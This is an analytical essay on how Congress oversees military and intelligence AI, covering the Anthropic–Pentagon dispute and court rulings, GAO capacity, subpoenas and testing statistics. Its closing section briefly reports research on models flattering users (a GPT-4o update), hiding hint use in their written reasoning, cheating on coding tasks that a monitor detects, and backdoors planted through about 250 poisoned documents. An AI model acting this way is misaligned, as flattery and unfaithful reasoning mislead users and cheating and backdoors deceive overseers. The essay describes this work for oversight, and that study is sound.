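Zegart tests her argument by imagining that the executive briefed Congress fully and immediately on everything. She thinks oversight would improve little, because the value of a briefing depends on the questions legislators ask. Rockefeller's first wiretapping briefing gives her some support, since he lacked the knowledge to question what he heard. But that was partly because the administration would not let him consult his staff.

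Secrecy also causes some of the weak motives Zegart describes. Satellite makers cannot campaign openly for a classified programme, and members cannot tell voters what they achieved in a closed session. In her thought experiment, Congress can see the files but the public cannot. If the public could see some of them, interest groups could form around the issues and legislators could win credit for acting. So a law requiring agencies to publish even a short unclassified report might motivate legislators more than one that adds another closed briefing.

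Later research challenges the use of hearings as the main measure of oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, used new data on a wider range of oversight actions and concluded that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Zegart had already conceded that nobody can count phone calls, or the plans that officials drop because they fear a hearing. But these omissions affect every committee, so they would explain the intelligence committees' low ranking only if those committees relied on informal contact much more than others do, which is possible but unproven.

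Oversight also depends on party loyalty and staffing. According to Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, a chamber holds more hearings on average when the president's opponents control it, but this effect disappears in committees with few staff.

### What the committee leaders knew about AI in the Iran war

In March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, reporters asked members of the House Armed Services Committee how the military was using AI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the military used software from the AI company Anthropic, paired with the Maven Smart System, to plan thousands of bombings. NOTUS published the members' answers in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

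Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress needed "a lot more information" and promised to press for classified briefings. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said he did not know enough to say whether a person always approved a strike. "My plate is full already," he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, said there was "never a situation where a human's not in the loop" when the military decides to use a weapon.

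Rogers's remark is the clearest recent evidence that members lack the motive to look, because as chairman he could have asked for a briefing and chose not to. It is also evidence that they lack time, since he was overseeing a whole department at war, and later that month he complained that members were not getting enough information about war plans. But whether a person approves each strike is a basic question about how the United States kills people, not a technical detail.

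Wittman may have been right, but the chairman of his own committee could not confirm it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not settle the matter either. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but, as Patel points out, does not explain what is appropriate or who decides. Even if an officer approved every strike, Congress would still need to know how much time she had to consider each one.

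The questions followed a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which served as a kind of fire alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of the company's models, citing fears of domestic mass surveillance and fully automated attacks. The Pentagon said it did not want to remove human oversight but would not let a contractor set conditions, and it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The quarrel, along with reports of a strike that killed children at a school in Minab, drew legislators' attention to software that the military was already using. At a hearing that week, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said that Congress had not set a clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations.

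By late April, a campaigner at the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risk, had noticed more interest from congressional offices, but legislation was still moving slowly, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google had meanwhile agreed to let the Pentagon use its model for any lawful purpose, including classified work. Congress cannot count on contractors to warn it of the next problem, because a company that objects in public may lose its contracts.

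### Competition with China

Congress may also avoid looking closely because, as Deeks noted, both parties want to beat China. A legislator who questions a military AI system risks appearing to slow her own country down. Opponents can blame her for delaying a system that works, but few voters will ever learn that she stopped a secret system that did not work.

Legislators evidently find time to learn about advanced chips when the target is a foreign rival. In June 2025 Darin LaHood, the only Republican on both the House intelligence committee and its select committee on China, was promoting a ban on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek on government devices. He told Axios in *LaHood on AI, China and export controls* (2025) that there was a strong appetite for the bill. A year later Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States must win the AI race, and praised a "historic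 package of bills" to tighten controls on technology exports.

These examples fit Deeks's argument but do not prove it, because a legislator can support export controls and still question the Pentagon. Rogers blamed his workload and did not mention China. Rivalry can also be a reason for scrutiny, because a targeting system that fails in combat would help China. A legislator could make that argument when asking for test results, without seeming to oppose the technology.

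### Congress's technical staff

Legislators worried about their lack of scientific advice long before AI. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that "we have to take a great deal on faith" when judging the executive's decisions. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment to study new technologies for congressional committees. It produced about 750 reports and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. According to the American Institute of Physics, by 1995 it had about 150 staff and cost $22 million a year. That year a new Republican majority ended its funding. Critics called its reports slow and sometimes biased, and said other bodies could do the work.

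Much of the job has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. It publishes long assessments and two-page summaries, briefs congressional staff and comments on draft bills. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Senate testimony by the GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), lists 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight have AI in the title and cover subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity and natural hazards, but none is about military targeting or intelligence analysis.

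GAO examines government AI in its ordinary audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI and recommended that they learn from past purchases. GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 is broader, covering autonomous systems and the reliability of decisions that rely on AI. GAO also intends to hire AI specialists faster, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*.

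But the GAO will have fewer people to help Congress oversee national security technology. In 2025 House members tried to cut its budget nearly in half. Gene Dodaro, then the GAO's head, warned that this would cost at least 2,200 jobs and undo Congress's effort to build its own scientific expertise (MeriTalk). The attempt failed, as Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026) recounts, but almost 200 employees left afterwards. The losses hit the GAO's IT group especially hard, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. The 2027 budget request would pay for 3,210 staff, about 10% fewer than in 2024.

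In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), that would write the GAO's science office into law. That would give the office firmer standing but not a secure budget. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without ever repealing the law that created it.

Auditors also need access. Intelligence agencies have long insisted, with a few exceptions, that the GAO has no right to audit them, as McClanahan (2024) complained in written testimony to a House subcommittee. A 2010 law let the director of national intelligence largely decide the GAO's role. The GAO has worked with intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, so it would have a better chance of examining a military targeting system than a CIA one. Elsewhere in government, some agencies have stopped answering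 the GAO's emails, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. For one study of a consumer protection agency, GAO analysts had to work from court filings and press releases.

Few people in Congress have both technical skill and the right clearance. In March 2008 about 1,000 of the GAO's 3,153 employees had top secret clearances, but only 73 had access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) (Federation of American Scientists). In 2020 about 280 Senate aides had SCI access, but they worked for the national security committees, so only 37 of the 100 senators could consult one of them (Bloomberg Government, *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*). The Senate changed its rules in 2021 to let each senator nominate one personal aide for SCI access.

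An aide with a clearance still sees only some programmes. War on the Rocks reports that some intelligence committee staff may know about sensitive NSA work and others about the CIA's, so often fewer than ten can oversee any one issue. Those few may be lawyers or budget analysts who cannot judge a model's test results. Deeks has suggested a joint committee on AI with a permanent expert staff. Outsiders cannot measure the present shortage, because the number of House aides with clearances was not public when First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) appeared, and neither was the number who understood machine learning.

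## Obtaining documents from agencies and AI companies

A cleared aide who understands machine learning still needs evidence. In a briefing, officials choose what to cover and how to phrase it, and they often speak from memory. An email, cable or test log is usually better evidence because its author wrote it during the work, for colleagues who needed the facts. Its wording also stays the same, so an investigator can compare it with other records and with what officials said later.

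In April 2007 Michael Hayden, then CIA director, testified to the Senate intelligence committee in a closed session about the agency's secret interrogations of terrorism suspects. Committee staff later compared his testimony with the CIA's own records, and the differences filled an appendix of more than 30 pages. Hayden had said, for example, that the CIA carefully screened its interrogators for judgment and maturity, but the records showed that it had used officers with known anger problems. Hayden denied misleading the senators, but without the records they could not have challenged his testimony in this way.

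An agency's report to Congress is closer to a briefing than to an internal record, because the agency knows who will read it. The Pentagon has reportedly begun using AI to draft some of the reports that Congress requires. A model can omit a problem or invent a detail even if no official meant to mislead. Committees that receive such reports have more reason to request the underlying records and the name of the official who checked the text.

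### Requests, subpoenas and executive privilege

Committees get most documents by asking for them. Agencies usually hand over something, because the committees that ask also write the laws and budgets the agencies depend on. A letter from a single member has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, but the majority party normally controls that decision, so a minority member can do little more than write letters. The Pentagon can withhold a document for months, as it has with its investigation of the strike on a school in Minab.

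Presidents resist subpoenas by claiming executive privilege, a constitutional right to keep some communications confidential. It covers advice to the president and, in the executive's view, many discussions inside agencies. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1974 but still ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial. The justices suggested they would give more weight to a claim based on military or diplomatic secrets. They did not decide how to weigh the privilege against a demand from Congress.

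If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold her in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The department belongs to the executive branch and has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold documents on the president's orders. Congress can also sue. A statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but the statute does not cover executive officials who refuse by claiming a governmental privilege.

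Suing for documents is slow. In October 2011 a House committee subpoenaed Justice Department records about Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents had let suspected traffickers buy guns in the hope of tracing them. Barack Obama claimed privilege in June 2012, and the House sued that August. In January 2016, when Obama had a year left in office, a judge ordered the department to hand over many of the records. The government's arguments for secrecy would have been stronger if the dispute had been about classified technology.

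The GAO has its own legal right to agency records and can sue for them, but not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. In 2002, a judge dismissed its best-known suit, over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general avoid many of these problems because they work inside the agency. They have a legal right to its records, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, but must then tell Congress.

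Inspectors general are vulnerable because the president can remove them. On 24 January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, reasoning that Trump could remove them again after giving proper notice.

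The inspector general offices kept working under acting heads. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's acting inspector general to examine Pete Hegseth's part in the Signal chat about the attack in Yemen. The December 2025 report concluded that Hegseth had broken department policy and could have put pilots at risk. Hegseth declined an interview, and the investigators relied partly on the messages that The Atlantic had published. The dismissals did not end critical reports, but an acting head who has seen 17 colleagues lose their jobs in one evening has reason to be cautious.

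Whistleblowers can tell Congress that a document exists. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern", such as a false statement to Congress, can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they got it within weeks. Despite the deadlines, a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard's tenure took more than nine months to reach even the Gang of Eight.

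### The Senate inquiry into CIA interrogation

The CIA began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, in August 2002, and briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees that September. The full Senate committee first heard about the programme on 6 September 2006, the day George W. Bush announced it to the public. In December 2007 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, instead offered the committee the written cables describing the sessions. Two aides spent many months reading them, and their account was so much harsher than the briefings that in March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 for a full inquiry.

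The committee, chaired by Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, agreed to unusual terms. Its staff worked in a CIA building in northern Virginia, on a computer network the agency had built for them, with a separate drive for their own work. CIA contractors read every document before the staff could see it. The agency eventually supplied more than six million pages without an index.

Republicans withdrew from the inquiry within months. The attorney general had widened a criminal investigation into the interrogations, and CIA officers would not give interviews while they might face charges. The staff instead used transcripts of interviews that the agency's inspector general had already conducted. Republicans later cited the lack of new interviews as the inquiry's main flaw. The criticism is fair because cables can also mislead, especially when the officers who write them want to reassure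 headquarters.

In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had already seen were disappearing from the network. According to Feinstein, the CIA removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 in May, and first denied it, then apologised. The agency also held back about 9,400 documents while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege. The committee requested them in writing three times in 2013. The White House never handed over the documents or formally claimed privilege, so the committee had no decision to challenge.

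The committee approved a report in December 2012 by nine votes to six. The final version ran to about 6,700 pages. In June 2013 the CIA disputed many of its conclusions, but committee staff had found an internal CIA review, prepared for the former director Leon Panetta, that supported some of them. The staff had taken part of a printed copy of the review to the Senate. In January 2014 CIA officers searched the staff's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review, and a CIA lawyer reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

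Feinstein described the search in a Senate speech that March. John Brennan, then CIA director, denied that his agency had hacked the committee. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's drive, or caused others to, and that the criminal complaint had no factual basis. Brennan apologised to Feinstein and her Republican counterpart. The Justice Department prosecuted no one, and a CIA review board recommended no discipline.

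The committee voted 11–3 in April 2014 to publish the report's summary and conclusions, then spent months negotiating with the CIA and the White House over what to black out. On 9 December 2014 it released about 525 pages, or 8% of the report. The committee found that the CIA's treatment of detainees was much more brutal than the agency had admitted, that its interrogation techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that it had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The CIA accepted that it had managed the programme badly in its early years but denied a systematic effort to mislead. The rest of the report is still secret, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the public cannot demand it under freedom of information law.

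The inquiry took five years and nine months from the vote to publication, even though it had a determined chair, cleared staff and an agency that had agreed to cooperate. If a committee took as long to investigate software whose maker replaced the model every month, the maker would have replaced it 69 times before the committee finished. The cables from 2002 still existed in 2009, but an agency has no obvious need to keep an outdated model, and nobody could rerun the tests without the old version.

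### When a company holds the records

Senate staff could learn what had happened to a prisoner by reading a cable, but investigators can't learn what an AI system did by reading its parameters. They have to rely on other records, such as the contract, the training data, the test results and the logs of what users asked and what the system answered. Agencies buy many of their AI systems, so companies may hold some of these records.

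Congress can enforce a subpoena against a company more easily than against an agency, because a company cannot claim executive privilege. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to enforce a subpoena against the head of Backpage, a website for classified advertisements, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. That took five months, compared with more than three years in the Fast and Furious case.

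The executive can still intervene when Congress subpoenas a company. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked it to help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but Gerald Ford's administration sued to stop it, arguing that the letters would reveal intelligence targets. The appeals court in Washington refused to rule for either branch and pushed them towards a compromise in which congressional staff would examine a sample of the records. An administration could sue in the same way to stop an AI company from handing over a classified contract.

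The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the AI model Claude made unusually detailed information about such records public. The table describes Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, and draws on Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

| Record | Who has it |
|---|---|
| How Anthropic trained the model | Anthropic |
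| Limits on use | Anthropic and the contractors through which the Pentagon gets Claude |
| Tests before each new model goes into use | The Pentagon and outside cloud providers; Anthropic neither runs nor supervises them |
| What Pentagon staff ask the model | The Pentagon; Anthropic cannot see it |
| Automatic risk scores for those prompts | Stored by the system, out of Anthropic's reach |

A subpoena to Anthropic would produce little about how the military used Claude. Congress would still need the Pentagon's records for that, and would face the usual obstacles to getting them. It would need records from both Anthropic and the Pentagon to find out whether, for example, a mistake in a targeting list came from the training data or from the way an officer phrased a request.

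### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The policy for Pentagon users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because they existed only in the contract. The Pentagon did not object to them when it gave the company a top secret facility clearance, or when it signed an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

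In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

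When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon would not give any supplier a veto over its decisions. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are in tension, because the label implies that the company endangers national security, while using the Act implies that the company is essential to it.

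Officials were also uneasy that Anthropic had asked questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the company reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude after reports that the military had used it in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The inquiry suggests that the supplier itself did not know how the military was using its model.

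On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

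### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation under the other law. The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers that this order undid the first, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the wider ban remained blocked.

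On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law she applied defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which does not describe a supplier that argues openly about contract terms.

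Government lawyers argued at a hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Judge Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The opacity argument would therefore make every other AI supplier a danger too.

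The appeals court ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, and does not require a bad motive. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may use it.

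Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

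### What Congress asked for and received

The law in the California case requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without this explanation. His lawyers argued that the omission was harmless. Lin disagreed, writing that Congress's failure to ask for more did not show what it would have done with a proper notice.

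The lawsuit produced information that the letters had left out. Even Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued, and the court's published ruling quotes Michael's memorandum and his emails with Amodei. In this case, a private company with money at stake obtained more from the Pentagon than the committees did. This disclosure depended on luck, since a supplier that accepted the terms would have had no reason to sue.

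On 26 February Common Cause (2026), a government watchdog, and two other organisations wrote to the leaders of five congressional committees. They wanted Hegseth to testify and the committees to request the contract terms, the Pentagon's internal assessments and any legal analysis behind the "all lawful purposes" standard. They also proposed regular reports on the AI in classified systems. Their letter overstated existing policy by saying that the Pentagon's directive requires "meaningful human control". A House Armed Services Committee staff member said that the committee was tracking the dispute but had not taken a position, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*.

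Individual members wrote letters. Whitesides (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Hegseth on 27 February to pause, arguing that the Pentagon should ask Congress for any new powers it needed and not resort to "brinkmanship with a single vendor". Hegseth announced the ban the same day.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes the AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The public learned that the agreements allow "lawful operational use" but almost nothing else about their terms. Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had written to Hegseth in March about Anthropic. In a second letter on 6 July, she complained that Congress had asked for details of the contracts and received nothing beyond that phrase.

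Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July, including changes proposed during negotiations. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower terms that it refused Anthropic, how it checks targets that AI suggests, and whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release a model. The Pentagon's announcement had cited usage as its measure of success. More than 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts in five months, but these figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

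The contract text would answer only part of Warren's question, because "lawful" depends on what the law forbids and who interprets it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on the models' reliability as of April 2026. Warren noted that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons in war. The Pentagon's lawyers would judge borderline uses, probably in classified opinions, so a committee would need those opinions as well as the contracts.

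Since 2023 the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. If it persuades a supplier to drop a contractual limit on such weapons, the directive does not change, so the Pentagon does not have to notify the committees.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's dealings with AI companies raised a different form of this problem in December 2026, because the agency may have had no contract to hand over. On 2 December it warned publicly that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption in current use. It urged organisations to switch to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press report.

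The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The account relied on anonymous sources, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it at that point.

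On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers testing unreleased models had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026)). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause.

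VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, added that private talks had been going on since the summer and also involved Google. He reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause, though it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the cooperation.

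There were good reasons for secrecy, since an early announcement could have shown attackers where to look. It is less clear whether the law required anyone to tell Congress. The requirement most likely to apply is the general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and a discovery that could let it, or China, read encrypted messages surely matters to its work. But the NSA also has the separate job of protecting American communications, and it could argue that a request to two companies was part of that job and not an intelligence activity, a term the statute barely defines.

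The other reporting duties fit the request less well. The request was not a covert action, because it did not aim to influence events abroad, and it was not a cyber operation. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would have had to notify the defence committees if it had put the findings in a special access programme. Agencies must also send new regulations to Congress, but a voluntary request to particular companies is not a regulation. So the government could have slowed some of the most consequential research in the country without triggering a clear duty to report it.

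The intelligence committees may have received a secret briefing anyway, though VandeHei's account does not mention one. A committee that wanted to check could ask the NSA for its messages to the companies and a list of the models it had held back, or subpoena the companies for their copies. The administration might then go to court to stop the companies from complying, as Ford's did with AT&T.

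## Judging whether an AI system works and stays within the law

Even if a committee has the contract, the logs, the test results, a working copy of the model and a cleared engineer to study them, it still has to judge whether the system works and whether officials use it lawfully. Because a trained model has no readable rules, the committee can settle fewer of these questions than it could with full access to an older surveillance programme, though more than the term "black box" suggests.

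### What full access leaves unanswered

The engineer might start with the training data. If the company that controls it hands it over, she can check where it came from and what it leaves out, but reading it will not reliably tell her what the model learned. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

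An enemy could exploit this gap by planting documents in a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on several language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, even when the model was 20 times larger than the smallest one tested. An inspector would struggle to find 250 documents among many millions.

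A model can also fail on inputs unlike its training data, and its confidence score may stay high when it does. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a missile in images taken at a slant. On images from a different sensor, taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence scores implied about 90%. An overseer can ask for tests in snow or smoke, but an enemy will look for conditions that were not tested.

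Updates can also change a model's behaviour without the developer noticing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model's manner felt slightly off. OpenAI had full access to the model and millions of users who could complain, whereas a classified system has far fewer users, who cannot complain in public.

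The engineer may also want to know why the model gave a certain answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, and an official might offer that text as the explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how far such text can be trusted. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

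*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), by another Anthropic team, directly traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Developers have since replaced all these models, so an overseer would need new tests of whichever one the agency uses.

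A model's written reasoning is still useful as a lead. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used a second model to look for cheating by a model doing programming tasks. The second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the first model's actions. If a surveillance model's reasoning mentions a person's religion, that is good evidence that religion played a part, but the lack of any mention proves little.

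### What an overseer can check without an explanation

An overseer can measure what a system does even if nobody can say why it does it.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate by condition | Test cases with known answers for each type of target, place and weather | Where the system fails | Test cases may be easier than those in war |
| Logs | The input, model version, output, time and officer's decision | What the system recommended and what officers did | A log does not record whether the target was correct |
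| Repeat runs | The stored input and the exact model version | Whether a recommendation was stable, and what would have changed it | The agency may have deleted the old version |
| Override rate | A record of each approval and rejection | Whether officers ever disagree with the system | A low rate fits both a good system and careless officers |

Error rates need to be broken down by condition because an average can hide a serious weakness. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30% in snow. The software has changed since then, so these figures are poor evidence of its present accuracy. They are still a reason for a committee to ask for a separate figure for each condition, alongside the figure for people doing the same job.

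A committee also needs to know how many tests support a claim. Suppose officials report that a program made no mistakes in 50 independent trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For 50 trials the limit is about 6%, so a program that is wrong once in every 17 or 18 cases could plausibly have passed.

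By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,750. If the committee wants that assurance separately for each combination of four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night, there are 24 combinations, which require about 72,000 trials without a failure. Software can process that many stored images quickly, but someone has to collect and label them first. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial than to 3,000.

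A program that recommends 13,000 targets with a 1% error rate will get about 130 wrong. Suppose 12,000 of the targets are vehicles, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 1,000 are buildings, with a rate of 7%. The program would then get 60 vehicles and 70 buildings wrong, which is still 1% overall. Officials could truthfully report 99% accuracy to a committee even though the program got about one building in 14 wrong.

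These calculations assume that someone has checked what each target was. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, according to Military Times. Without that verification, even a complete log of the system's recommendations isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

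An engineer can investigate a single disputed result by running the same image again, then removing one feature at a time, such as a parked lorry, to see when the result changes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs. Even with the same input, a rerun does not always reproduce the original answer. Horace He and colleagues (2025), at the company Thinking Machines Lab, gave a language model the same question 1,000 times with its random variation switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of how the servers grouped users' requests, and all 1,000 were identical after the team rewrote the software. An agency can therefore make its systems repeatable if it does so before something goes wrong.

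Override rates are the hardest of these measures to interpret. If officers reject 1% of recommendations from a program that errs 1% of the time, they may be catching every mistake, or they may be rejecting correct recommendations and approving mistaken ones. A committee can find out by asking the agency to plant known errors in exercises and count how many the officers catch. Airport security already tests baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray screens.

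### How people respond to machine advice

An officer who approves each target is a safeguard only if she disagrees with the software when it is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested when people defer to AI, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, then could change their answer after receiving advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

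The participants were ordinary members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' existing knowledge of AI rather than training them, so their result does not prove that a short training course would make officers too trusting. The result is still a good reason to test officers after such a course before relying on them as a check.

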